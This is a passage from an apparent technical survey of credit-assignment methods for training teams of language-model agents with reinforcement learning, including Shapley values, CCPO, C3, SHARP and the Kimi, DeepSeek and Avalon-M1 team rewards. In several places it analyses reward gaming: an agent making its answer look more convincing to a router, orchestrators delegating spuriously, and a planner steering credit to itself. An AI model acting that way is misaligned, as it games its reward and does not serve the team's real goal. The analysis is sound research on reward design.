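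The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the team's reward among its members. Imagine that the agents join one at a time and that each receives the amount by which the reward rises when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average receipt over all possible orders. If $N$ is the set of $n$ agents and $v(S)$ is what the group $S$ earns, then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

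Take a coder and two testers with interchangeable skills. A team without the coder earns 0, the coder alone earns 0.4, and the coder with one or both testers earns 1.0. For COMA, suppose that the coder writes a good program 80% of the time and otherwise one that earns nothing, and that each tester writes useful tests half the time. In one attempt all three do well:

| Agent | Difference reward | COMA | Shapley value |
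|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 1.0 − 0 = 1.0 | 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Tester 1 | 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 | 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 | 0.1 |
| Tester 2 | 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 | 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 | 0.1 |

An agent's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across the six orders in which the agents can join. The coder adds 0.4 in the two orders where it joins first and 1.0 in the four where it joins after at least one tester, so its value is 0.8. A tester adds 0.6 in the one order where it joins second, right after the coder, and nothing in the other five, so its value is 0.1.

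Each tester's difference reward is zero because the team would earn the same reward with only the other tester. A designer who dropped every agent with a zero would remove both testers and cut the team's reward to 0.4. The zeros do less harm in training, because the testers also learn from attempts in which one of them writes useless tests. In those attempts, the other's difference reward is 0.6 for useful tests and 0 for useless ones.

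The Shapley value gives both testers credit, but it can train an agent to choose an answer that is worse for the team. Suppose agent 1 can write a self-contained answer, worth 0.6 alone and 0.8 with its partner, or a specialised one, worth 0.2 alone and 1.0 with its partner. The partner alone earns 0.5. Agent 1's Shapley value is ½(0.6) + ½(0.8 − 0.5) = 0.45 for the self-contained answer and ½(0.2) + ½(1.0 − 0.5) = 0.35 for the specialised one, so agent 1 would learn to write the self-contained answer, even though the team scores higher with the specialised one. The difference rewards are 0.3 for the self-contained answer and 0.5 for the specialised one, so they would train agent 1 to write the better answer for the team. The Shapley value gives the wrong ranking because it also counts how the agent would do in smaller teams that never run. Ben-Gal and Tong conclude more generally that when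 a method removes agents, only the comparison with the full team is sure to preserve the team's gradient.

A full Shapley calculation also needs the value of every possible group. Three agents form 8 groups, counting the empty one, and ten form 1,024.

### Removing the thinker, or asking for ratings

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, applied the removal idea to a pair of language models. A thinker writes out some reasoning, and a solver reads it and gives the final answer. In their method, CCPO, the solver also answers each problem without the thinker's notes, and the thinker's credit is

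$$\Delta_1 = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\text{solo}}$$

The program compares this with a running average and maps it to the range from −1 to 1. The solver gets no such score, because the team couldn't produce a final answer without it. The solver's reward is $g z_{\text{joint}} + (1-g) z_{\text{solo}}$, where each $z$ is a result relative to its running average and $g$ rises with the thinker's past usefulness.

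With four attempts per problem, shared-reward training generates four thinker outputs and four solver outputs. CCPO adds four solo answers, which raises the total from eight outputs to twelve, and it also requires four more checks.

This comparison probably doesn't reduce noise for the thinker. The joint and solo answers are sampled separately, so they share only the problem's difficulty, which GRPO already removes by subtracting the group mean. If the pair solves a problem 60% of the time and the solver alone 50%, the joint reward has a variance of 0.24. Subtracting a separate solo result adds 0.25, roughly doubling it. Li and colleagues prove that their baseline can lower the variance, but they compare it with a shared reward from which nothing has been subtracted.

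With GRPO, CCPO scored higher than a shared reward on MATH500 for all four base models, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points, or 5 to 11 problems. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. On AMC23, a small set of competition problems, CCPO scored 10 to 15 points higher with three models and 12.5 points lower with the fourth. Li and colleagues ran each combination once and did not match the amount of computation.

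Their second method, SEPO, uses the agents' opinions. A checker scores the final answer as +1 or −1, and each agent rates its own contribution and its partner's on a fixed scale. A weighted average of the two ratings of an agent gives its score $s_i$, and its share is $w_i = s_i/(s_1+s_2)$. With $\bar w_i$ as the agent's average share over attempts at the same problem, its reward is

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.2\,(w_i - \bar w_i) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -1 - 0.2\,(w_i - \bar w_i) & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

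An agent with a large share gets more of the credit for a right answer and more of the blame for a wrong one. The ratings require a little more text from each agent but no additional attempts.

Li and colleagues keep the adjustment for peer ratings small so that the reward depends mainly on correctness, but normalisation can undo this. If every attempt at an easy problem succeeds, subtracting the group mean removes the checker's score and leaves only the differences in ratings. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, then scales these differences up to the usual size of an advantage. For example, if half the rewards are 1.04 and half are 0.96, the advantages become +1 and −1. On problems the team always solves, the agents therefore learn only from each other's ratings.

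Li and colleagues compared all three rewards using GSPO, a relative of GRPO. Averaging their five benchmarks gives:

| Team | Shared reward (%) | CCPO (%) | SEPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen2.5 models, 1.5B | 33.9 | 34.2 | 32.9 |
| Two Olmo 3 models, 7B | 60.1 | 59.7 | 60.3 |
| One of each | 58.0 | 60.4 | 59.5 |

They conclude that both methods outperform the shared reward, but each method did worse than the shared reward in one of the three teams. Most of the gain in the mixed team comes from the two smallest benchmarks.

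### Replaying the team from a recorded point

Chen and colleagues object to removing agents because it changes what later agents receive. A solver that normally receives a plan gets a prompt without one, which may never happen in a real attempt. The comparison then measures the value of having a planner at all, rather than whether this plan was better than the planner's other plans. They prove that the resulting error doesn't shrink with more samples. The error is at most the range of rewards that the later agent's possible inputs can lead to, multiplied by how much the removal changes the distribution of those inputs.

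They estimated the error at one point in each of 150 maths problems, by deleting the first agent's message in a three-agent team. In the 52 problems where that message had the most influence and different messages led to different results, the error averaged +0.02, but its average absolute size was 0.20. Some of that is sampling noise, because each estimate came from few runs.

The error matters when comparing one agent's credit with another's, but much less for training, because it is the same for every message an agent might have written at that point. Chen and colleagues note that the ranking of these messages stays the same, and an algorithm that subtracts their average removes the error completely.

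Their own method, C3, replaces one message and replays the rest:

1. The team works on a problem, and the program records everything each agent reads and writes.
2. The program returns to a recorded point and has the agent write several alternative messages from the same prompt.
3. For each alternative, the later agents finish the task one or more times.
4. An alternative's advantage is its average final reward minus the average for the other alternatives.

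In training, a reasoner wrote two plans, and an actor wrote four answers from each. Suppose plan A leads to three right answers and plan B to one. Plan A's advantage is 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5, and plan B's is −0.5. A right answer based on plan A gets 1 − 2/3 = +0.33, while the only right answer based on plan B gets 1 − 0 = +1, since the actor succeeded despite a poor plan. MALT samples a similar tree but turns the averages into good and bad labels, whereas C3 trains on the averages directly.

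This tree contains 10 messages, compared with 16 in eight separate attempts by the pair, so C3 can use fewer training tokens than training on a shared reward. In a run with answers of up to 2,048 tokens, C3 used 120 million training tokens, MAPPO, which uses a critic, used 192 million, and MAGRPO used 214 million. MAGRPO's figure is inflated because its training broke down and its answers grew to the limit. C3's plans are less varied, because the reasoner tries two per problem instead of eight.

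With a limit of 512 tokens, C3 scored 82.8% on MATH500, MAGRPO 74.5% and MAPPO 69.3%, averaged over five training runs each. C3's 8.3-point lead over MAGRPO has a 95% interval of 7.5 to 9.1, which makes it much stronger evidence than CCPO's gains. The difference was not statistically significant on the other three benchmarks. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained model already scored 88.5%, C3 reached 89.5%, and MAGRPO had reached 89.0% before it broke down. Much of the gain at 512 tokens may therefore come from learning to answer within a tight limit.

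Chen and colleagues also tested how well C3 ranks alternative messages. With four continuations per message, its rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 fresh continuations. The correlation between two such references was 0.73. A critic trained on C3's data had a correlation of only 0.29 with the reference.

Opening messages are harder to rank in long chains. When the data was split in half, the two halves' rankings of opening messages had a correlation of 0.64 for a two-agent team but 0.01 for a ten-agent chain. The formula for C3's sampling noise doesn't include the number of agents. The ranking fails because the first agent in the ten-agent chain only restates the problem, and the restatements are about equally useful.

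The method also requires a complete record, which must include tool results, stored memories and decisions about who acts next unless the program can draw them again from the same distribution. If a replay depends on a website that has since changed, the guarantee no longer holds.

### A Shapley method that removes one agent at a time

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, which trains a planner and the workers it delegates searches and other subtasks to. They all use the same weights. Each agent's reward is a weighted sum of the team's result, the agent's credit and the share of its tool calls that were valid.

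The paper presents the Shapley formula but does not compute it because there would be too many groups to evaluate. Instead, it gives each worker a difference reward, which is the team's result minus the result with that worker masked out. The coder's two testers would both receive zero, as before. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero.

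The method needs one extra evaluation per worker in each attempt. It keeps the number this low by preserving the other agents and their interactions when it masks a worker, which can hide what the worker did. Suppose worker 1 finds a date and the planner copies it into worker 2's instructions. When worker 1 is masked, the date is still in those instructions, so the team still succeeds and worker 1 gets no reward. Because worker 1's output affects the baseline, Ben-Gal and Tong's guarantee does not apply.

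The planner's credit has a different problem, because a planner that could answer a question alone earns more credit by making the answer depend on a worker.

With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, SHARP averaged 32.6% on four sets of research questions. The best earlier method, MATPO, which rewards all its agents with the team's result, averaged 30.8%. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, accuracy was 47.0% without the credit term, 47.6% with credit for the planner only, 48.0% with credit for the workers only and 50.8% with both. The paper's headline gain of 14.05% is over multi-agent baselines in general, including weaker ones.

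Even after training, masking a worker changed the result from right to wrong in only 13.0% of cases and from wrong to right in 4.4%. In the remaining 83%, the worker's credit was zero, so the term that distinguishes SHARP from a shared reward usually adds nothing.

### Rewarding only the agent whose answer is used

Ben-Gal and Tong mainly study teams in which several agents answer the same question and a router picks one answer. A program grades only that answer. The obvious individual reward is winner-take-all, which rewards only the agent whose answer the router picked.

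Suppose the router picks agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2. The expected amounts are:

| Agent 1's answer | Agent 2's answer | Shared reward | Winner-take-all reward for agent 1 | Agent 1's contribution | Reward displaced from agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

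Agent 1's contribution is the shared reward minus the reward the team would receive with agent 2 alone. In every row, winner-take-all gives agent 1 its contribution plus the reward agent 2 would have received without it.

The theorem extends this to training. Let $U_i$ be the expected reward that agent $i$ collects by being picked, so that the team's expected reward is $J = U_1 + \dots + U_n$. Winner-take-all moves agent $i$ in the direction that raises $U_i$, which differs from the direction that raises $J$ by

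$$\nabla_i U_i - \nabla_i J = -\nabla_i \sum_{j \neq i} U_j$$

The agent ignores any reward it takes from the others. When both answers are right, for example, agent 1 can gain by making its answer look more convincing to the router, although the team gains nothing. This bias disappears if the router's choice doesn't depend on what the answers say.

Ben-Gal and Tong checked this in eight small simulated systems where they could calculate the gradients exactly. Winner-take-all did worse than the shared reward in all eight. On average it achieved 85% of the possible improvement, compared with 99% for the shared reward.

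### Three agents: less noise but no better training

Three Llama models of 3 billion parameters were then trained on GSM8K, with a router that learned which answers to pick. Measuring an agent's contribution is hard because only the picked answer is graded. A standard correction estimates the reward for every answer, then divides the error in the graded answer's estimate by the router's probability of picking that answer. When the router is confident, this can multiply the error for an unlikely pick by 50 or 100.

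A method's noise can be measured by dividing the mean squared size of its updates by the same figure for a shared reward. For the removal estimate, this ratio was 1.9 early in training and 15.4 later, as the router grew more confident. The exact contribution would have had a ratio of 0.37. Ben-Gal and Tong therefore designed a hybrid that avoids the risky division and scores ungraded answers by how many other answers to the problem agree with them. Its ratio was 0.73.

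Lower noise should allow faster learning, and they recorded four predictions before the training runs:

- The hybrid would gain more than the removal estimate.
- The shared reward would also gain more than the removal estimate.
- The hybrid would do at least as well as the shared reward.
- The least noisy method would gain most and the noisiest least.

All four failed. Over seven runs of 500 updates each, accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points with the shared reward, 3.4 with the removal estimate and 3.3 with the hybrid. These differences were too small to show which method was best.

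After five runs, the hybrid led the removal estimate by 2.9 points, with a p-value of 0.007. Ben-Gal and Tong completed only two of the three remaining planned runs, and the lead disappeared when these were included. In one of them, a hybrid-trained agent stopped writing its final answers in the required form, and its accuracy fell from 54% to 22%. Most comparisons in this literature use fewer runs than the five that produced this misleading result.

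### Nine agents: a clearer advantage

The noise from teammates grows with the team, as the earlier derivation showed, so Ben-Gal and Tong repeated the test with nine agents. Three were untrained. The other six filled two roles, with three identical copies in each. In each role, one copy learned from the shared reward, one from winner-take-all and one from a removal estimate that uses agreement between answers. The copies in a role saw the same problems, picks and rewards, so luck affected them equally.

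The router picked an answer at random, giving each a one-in-nine chance. This removed winner-take-all's bias and kept the removal estimate from dividing by a number close to zero. The three signals therefore had the same expected update and differed only in noise.

Before training, Ben-Gal and Tong measured the noise relative to a shared reward for teams of three sizes. These are the ratios for one of the two roles:

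| Agents | Winner-take-all | Removal estimate | Exact contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

With random picks, agent $i$'s exact contribution is its own result minus the others' average, divided by $n$. Its square therefore shrinks roughly as $1/n^2$, while a shared reward stays as variable as before. The removal estimate improves more slowly because it still depends on guesses for the ungraded results. A ratio of 0.41 means that a shared reward needs about 2.4 times as many attempts to make an update equally precise, and a ratio of 0.09 means about 11 times as many.

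Ben-Gal and Tong trained 21 teams at five learning rates, which set the size of each update. They counted an agent as collapsed if its accuracy ended more than 5 points below its accuracy before training.

| Learning rate | Gain, shared reward (points) | Gain, winner-take-all (points) | Gain, removal estimate (points) | Collapsed, shared reward | Collapsed, removal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
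| 0.000005 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.00004 | −45.2 | −10.9 | −7.5 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| 0.00008 | −58.4 | −56.0 | −49.7 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The planned test covered the three lowest rates, with 15 teams and two roles. The removal estimate beat the shared reward in 24 of the 30 comparisons (p = 0.000075), by 8.8 points on average. About three-quarters of that average comes from the rate of 0.00002, where the shared reward often collapsed. With each method at its own best rate, the removal estimate led by 5.5 points, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 20. It also beat winner-take-all in 21 of 30 comparisons, but that result could be due to chance (p = 0.071).

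This is good evidence that a less noisy signal helps in a larger team, mainly by allowing bigger updates. But the team was an easy case because its agents did not interact, and when one agent's answer was picked at random, the team's expected reward was the agents' average accuracy. Grading each agent's own answer would have given the right incentive with even less noise, and the removal estimate approximated that grade using the other agents' answers.

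With the learned router from the earlier experiment, the ratio for six agents was 0.18 early in training and 0.93 later, so most of the benefit disappeared as the router became confident. The ratio also depends on the algorithm. Ben-Gal and Tong left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and restoring it raised the hybrid's ratio in the three-agent team from 0.73 to 1.92, because the division enlarges small signals again.

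### Choices the designer still has to make

These methods replace the formula for each role with decisions about how to make the comparison:

| Method | What the program compares | Judge | Other choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO | Team with and without the thinker | Answer checker | Solver's reward, two scaling factors, speed of the running averages |
| SEPO | Agents' ratings of each other | Answer checker and the agents | Rating scale, weight of self-ratings, sizes of credit and blame |
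| C3 | Alternative messages from one point | Answer checker | Number of alternatives and continuations, what to record |
| SHARP | Team with and without each worker | Answer checker and tool-call checker | Three reward weights, scale of the planner's credit |
| Removal estimate | Router's choice with and without an agent | Answer checker and agreement between answers | How to estimate ungraded results, how random to keep the router |

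Most of these choices don't have to be made again for each role, which saves work compared with the formulas in *Stronger-MAS*. But the choice of comparison can change an agent's score substantially. In the routing example, suppose that both answers are right and that agent 1 is right 60% of the time. Removing agent 1 gives it a score of 0. Comparing its answer with its own average, as COMA does, gives 1 − (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.32. Both scores lead to the same update on average, but a designer who used them to decide which agent to keep would reach different conclusions.

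Some team rewards can't be calculated when one agent's output is missing. MAGRPO's reward for summaries depends on the ratio of the second summary's length to the first's, so there is no ratio to score without the first summary. The designer would have to substitute a default text, and a very short or very long one would change every score. Sampling another summary from the same agent avoids this problem but requires generating more text.

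The team's reward also still has to be right, because these methods only work out each agent's effect on it.

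## Large agent teams trained with team rewards

Methods that calculate each agent's contribution need extra runs or estimates, and researchers have mostly tested them on small models in teams of two or three. Three developers of much larger systems have described how they trained agent teams, and none mentions such a calculation. Moonshot AI trained one agent in each team and left the others unchanged. DeepSeek combined the reward for the task with a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for slowness. General Reasoning gave every agent the same score.

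OpenAI and Anthropic also run agent teams, in Codex and Claude Code, but Zhang notes that neither company has publicly disclosed whether it rewards coordination in training.

### Kimi K2.5: only the orchestrator learns

Moonshot AI released its Kimi K2.5 model in early 2026 with a mode called Agent Swarm. One agent, the orchestrator, splits a task into subtasks and starts up to 100 subagents to work on them in parallel.

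In *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), training updates only the orchestrator. The subagents are copies of the model saved earlier in its training, and their weights do not change. Training treats their outputs as information given to the orchestrator, like search results, so it does not reinforce the words in them.

The Kimi Team give two reasons for this design. First, whether the final answer is correct does not show which subagents did good work, so it is unclear how to assign credit. Second, training is more stable when the subagents do not change, because the orchestrator has a steadier environment to learn in. The team did, however, start with small subagents to save computation and switch to larger ones partway through.

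The drawback is that the subagents can't learn to suit the orchestrator. In Zhao and colleagues' route-finding puzzles, agents that trained together did far better than agents that trained separately. This may matter less for Kimi because many of its subtasks are self-contained searches. They resemble the voters' work in Zeng and colleagues' study, where a model trained alone did as well as a team trained together.

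#### Two temporary bonuses

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The Kimi Team use a mixed reward for a single role, the orchestrator. The main part, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the result of the whole task. The orchestrator also earns $r_{\text{parallel}}$ for starting subagents and $r_{\text{finish}}$ for the share of subtasks that they complete.

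The bonus for starting subagents addresses what they call serial collapse, in which the orchestrator stops delegating and does everything itself. Suppose that early in training it solves 50% of tasks when it works alone but only 30% when it delegates, because it still divides the work badly. If it were rewarded only for results, it would learn to stop delegating before it became good at it. If $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are both 0.15 and delegating earns both bonuses in full, the average reward is 0.6 for delegating and 0.5 for working alone, so it keeps practising delegation.

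A bonus for starting subagents can lead to the opposite fault, in which the orchestrator starts many of them without dividing the task usefully. The Kimi Team call this spurious parallelism. The second bonus counters it by rewarding only finished subtasks, but can't remove the problem entirely, since an orchestrator could assign trivial subtasks that always get finished.

The Kimi Team therefore reduce both weights to zero over the course of training. With permanent bonuses, the orchestrator would delegate even when this made the result worse. If it could solve an easy question 90% of the time alone and 80% with subagents, the weights above would give an average reward of 1.1 for delegating and 0.9 for working alone. Once the weights reach zero, the reward depends only on the result, so working alone gets the higher average. The bonuses can still have a lasting effect, because they determine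 which skills the orchestrator has practised by then.

#### Counting only the longest branch

The Kimi Team also limit how long an attempt may take, measured in critical steps:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right)$$

Here $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps that the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ is the number that subagent $i$ takes. Of the subagents in each stage, only the one that takes the most steps counts. If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents take 12, 5 and 3, the stage counts as 13 steps. Dividing the subagents' 20 steps into 7, 7 and 6 reduces the count to 8, while adding a fourth subagent with a trivial task does not reduce it. The limit therefore favours an even division of the work.

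On broad searches that collect many items, the swarm was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its F1 score for the items it found was 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for the single agent. These results don't show whether the subagents would have done better or worse if they had learned too.

### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for delay

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek, 2026) describes a 552-billion-parameter model with an Agent Team mode. In this mode, a lead agent starts teammates that stay until the work is done, message one another and edit shared files. The reward combines task performance, a bonus for delegating and communicating, and a penalty for what DeepSeek calls derived latency.

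Derived latency estimates how long the work would take on a machine with a fixed speed. The program builds a graph of the agents' steps and which ones had to wait for others. It assigns each step a time based on how many tokens were read and written, adds the measured running time of any tools, and takes the total time of the chain of dependent steps that takes longest. Unlike elapsed time, derived latency barely depends on how busy the servers were.

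The bonus and the penalty partly counteract each other. A lead that delegates a job and then waits for it lengthens the chain, which increases the penalty. But a message between two teammates whose work isn't on the longest chain adds almost nothing to the penalty, so the bonus may also reward needless messages. DeepSeek's description gives no weights for the three parts and mentions no plan to phase out the bonus. It also doesn't specify whether the lead and its teammates all learn from the same total.

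In preliminary tests, DeepSeek gave teams and single agents the same deadlines on two sets of long programming tasks, and the teams did better at every deadline. On ProgramBench, which asks agents to rebuild whole programs, 30.0% of the team's attempts passed nearly all the tests after eight hours, compared with 20.4% for a single agent. On FrontierSWE v2, the team scored 32.9% after 20 hours and the single agent scored 28.2%. However, several agents working at once can use far more tokens before a deadline, so giving them equal time does not give them equal computation. DeepSeek also compared the best team configuration with the best single-agent one and did not vary the reward.

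### Avalon-M1: one score for every agent

General Reasoning trained every agent in teams of up to nine on one collective reward, an approach that Moonshot had avoided (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026, *Avalon-M1*). Its model, Avalon-M1-Mini, has 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token.

One copy of the model acts as chief executive (CEO). It reads the task, decides which specialists to hire and writes each one a job title, such as "Data Engineer", and a description. It can hire up to eight and dismiss them later. The agents share files, post on a message board and can read everything their teammates have written. They all use the same weights, so they differ only in their instructions and what they have seen.

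The reward is the total that the whole team earns. For an attempt by $n$ agents, including the CEO,

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T_k} r_{k,t}$$

where $r_{k,t}$ is whatever agent $k$ earned from the task at token $t$, and $T_k$ is the number of tokens in that agent's record. The algorithm compares this total with those of 15 other attempts at the same task and applies the resulting advantage to every token that any agent wrote. If a team does better than average although one specialist broke the build twice, the update reinforces that specialist's words as strongly as those of the agent who repaired the damage. A lazy agent collects the same advantage too.

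#### Why the time limit matters

A shared reward alone gives a team no reason to work in parallel if one agent could earn the same total by working longer. Zarov and colleagues therefore stop every attempt after a set time and count what the team has earned by then. The time limit starts at two hours and rises to just over five.

Suppose a single agent gets another 10% of a program's tests to pass each hour. A team spends the first half-hour hiring and planning, then adds 20% an hour. After two hours, the agent has reached 20% and the team 30%. After five hours, the figures are 50% and 90%. With no time limit, both would reach 100% and earn the same reward.

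This works best on tasks where partial progress can be scored, such as by passed tests, trading profits or points in a game, so Zarov and colleagues chose many tasks of that kind. If a task gives a reward only on completion, stopping early can leave nothing to learn from.

### The parts that people still set by hand

The collective reward removed the need for a formula for each role, but Zarov and colleagues added several rules. Some are masks, which exclude text from the training update.

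| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Penalty for a malformed tool call | 0.1 per token of the turn |
| Penalty for a tool call that causes an error | 0.05 per token of the step |
| Penalty for hiring too few agents | Proportional to the number of unfilled places, with a weight for each environment |
| Mask for inaction | Excludes attempts that earn exactly zero, in several environments where agents can also lose points |
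| Mask for repetition | Excludes a passage of up to 32 tokens that repeats at least 20 times and covers at least 300 tokens |
| Mask for misplaced tool calls | Excludes turns in which a tool call appears inside the model's reasoning |
| Time limit | Two hours at first, rising steadily to just over five |

They also used a different advantage formula for tasks such as betting and trading, to make the agents avoid ruinous losses.

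Like Moonshot's bonus for starting subagents, the hiring penalty keeps the CEO from working alone before it has learned to run a team. But Zarov and colleagues don't describe reducing the penalty to zero, and a full team isn't always the best one. On IMO-ProofBench-Advanced, a set of hard mathematical proofs, the trained model scored 45.2% when it could hire four specialists and 39.0% when it could hire eight. The penalty would have lowered the CEO's reward for hiring only four when eight were allowed, even though four may have been the better choice.

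The penalties for tool errors may make the scheme slightly less collective than its name suggests. Zarov and colleagues define them per token of the faulty turn, and their software can attach a reward to the turn that earned it. If they applied the penalties that way, each agent is penalized for its own faulty calls, which adds a small individual component to the reward. If they instead added the penalties to the team's total, all the agents share them.

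None of these rules depends on an agent's role. This matters because the CEO invents the roles during the task, so nobody can write a reward formula in advance for, say, a "Quantitative Analyst". A designer who wanted separate rewards would need a general method, such as estimating what the team would have earned without each agent, or asking a model to judge each agent's work. The software already collects judgements of the second kind, since the CEO must score each remaining specialist from 0 to 10 when a task ends. Zarov and colleagues don't describe using these scores in training.

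The three systems compare as follows:

| System | Agents that learn | Reward besides the task result | What discourages slow work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | The orchestrator | Temporary bonuses for starting subagents and finishing subtasks | A limit on critical steps |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Not specified | A bonus for delegating and communicating | A penalty for derived latency |
| Avalon-M1-Mini | All, with one set of weights | Penalties for tool errors and unfilled places | A time limit |

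### What Avalon-M1's teams achieved

Zarov and colleagues trained the model for 200 steps on 147 environments, which are sets of tasks with their own tools and scoring. Its average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, with gains on 12 of them. That average combines runs where the model worked alone with runs where it had up to two, four or eight hires, so it doesn't separate better teamwork from better work by a single agent.

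Zarov and colleagues ran the finished model in different ways to measure what the team itself adds. With eight hires, it beat the single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 points higher. Two benchmarks, mathematical proofs and JobBench (a set of professional tasks), account for more than half of that average gain.

They also tested two other ways of spending more computation. In one, a single agent could not submit its answer until it had written as many tokens as the eight-hire team. In the other, eight agents worked separately and the model then chose one of their answers. These are some of the results:

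| Benchmark | One agent (%) | Eight hires (%) | One agent, equal tokens (%) | Eight separate attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| JobBench | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| DRACO-Internal (research reports) | 50.5 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| BrowseComp-Internal (hard searches) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 Hard (coding) | 27.5 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
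| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (coding) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
| ProgramBench (coding) | 30.6 | 31.2 | – | – |

The rise from 23.8% to 39.0% on the proofs almost disappears when the single agent writes as many tokens as the team. Zarov and colleagues ran this test on 14 benchmarks. On the 11 where the team beat the single agent, equal tokens recovered about four fifths of the gain. That share overstates the team's advantage because it leaves out the benchmarks where the team did worse. Over all 14, the share is about nine tenths, and the team leads by only 0.4 points on average.

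The clearer benefit is speed. Measured by derived latency, the team took about a third as long as the single agent with the same number of tokens, averaging 48 minutes per proof compared with 132. The team was also nearly twice as fast as eight separate attempts, which require waiting for the slowest agent and then choosing between the answers.

Eight hires did not help with coding. The team solved two fewer of the 51 tasks on SWE-Bench Pro and six fewer of the 89 on Terminal-Bench, so the safest reading is that it gained nothing. Two hires did better on SWE-Bench Pro, at 35.3%, but that is only four more tasks than the single agent solved. DeepSeek's teams did improve on ProgramBench, but they used a much larger model, and DeepSeek counted the attempts that passed nearly all the tests, whereas Zarov and colleagues counted the share of tests passed.

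#### What the training taught

All the columns in the table use the same weights, trained with the same reward, so they compare only ways of running the model. Better evidence about the training comes from running other models in the same team software. Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA built from the same base model, scored an average of 2.7 points lower as an eight-hire team than alone. Inkling Small, a larger model, scored 5.2 points lower.

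Avalon-M1-Mini's gain of 3.6 points suggests that it learned to use a team that otherwise hinders performance. Zarov and colleagues caution that the other models may simply have been unfamiliar with the software. Any training in that software might have fixed this, whatever the reward.

### No comparison with credit for each agent

Zarov and colleagues report no run that gave each agent separate credit. They conclude that such credit is "not a prerequisite" for learning useful teamwork in these settings. Their results support the claim that a collective reward is sufficient, and count against the idea that a designer must freeze most of a large team to train it at all. The results provide no evidence that a collective reward is better than an alternative, and Zarov and colleagues present their method as a baseline for later comparisons.

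They also lacked the computing power for another comparison run, which would have trained a single agent on the same tasks with the same amount of computation. Without it, we can't tell how much of the rise from 46.3% to 51.8% required training in teams. One fifth of the training attempts already used a single agent, and the model started from only 38,374 worked examples, so ordinary reinforcement learning could have improved it a lot.

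There are signs that separate credit might have helped. Zarov and colleagues list three sources of noise in their training signal: attempts can run to millions of tokens, several agents share each score, and 147 environments share the limited space in each update. They dealt with the noise mainly by using a very large number of attempts. The number of tasks per update grew from 200 to up to 900, with 16 attempts at each task, so each update used between 3,200 and 14,400 attempts. Teams made about four fifths of these attempts.

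Even so, they estimate that their batches remained below the critical batch size, the point beyond which further attempts add little. If noise was still slowing learning, a less noisy signal for each agent could have helped the model learn more from the same computation. They are also unsure whether one collective score would work for teams of hundreds of agents. In the simple model of noise from the theory section, an agent in a team of 100 needs about 11 times as many attempts as one in a team of nine.

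### The roles that emerged

The agents still specialised under the collective reward. In software projects, the share of hires titled lead engineer rose from about 1% to 11%. These leads made twice as many building-related tool calls as the other specialists, so managing was not their main work. The other specialists read the lead's record 15 times as often as a peer's.

Opening plans for software projects also changed during training. Early on, 71% of them divided the program into components and gave each to a different agent. By the end, that share had fallen to 36%, while the share that gave most of the code to one agent and had others test and review it had risen from 22% to 49%. Across all tasks, the share of teams in which an agent reviewed another agent's work rose from 40% to 67%.

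The share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%. A shared reward should encourage this behavior, as in the helping game.

This is the strongest support so far for Liu and colleagues' view, in the MAGRPO paper, that a joint reward lets agents specialise as the task requires. Nobody told the model to put one agent in charge of the code. But the software imposed a structure in which a CEO hires specialists, and the base model was trained on a great deal of text about how people organise companies. Without a run under a different reward, we can't attribute the specialisation to the collective score alone. Zarov and colleagues also leave open how much each of these habits improved the results.

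#### Cooperation outside the training tasks

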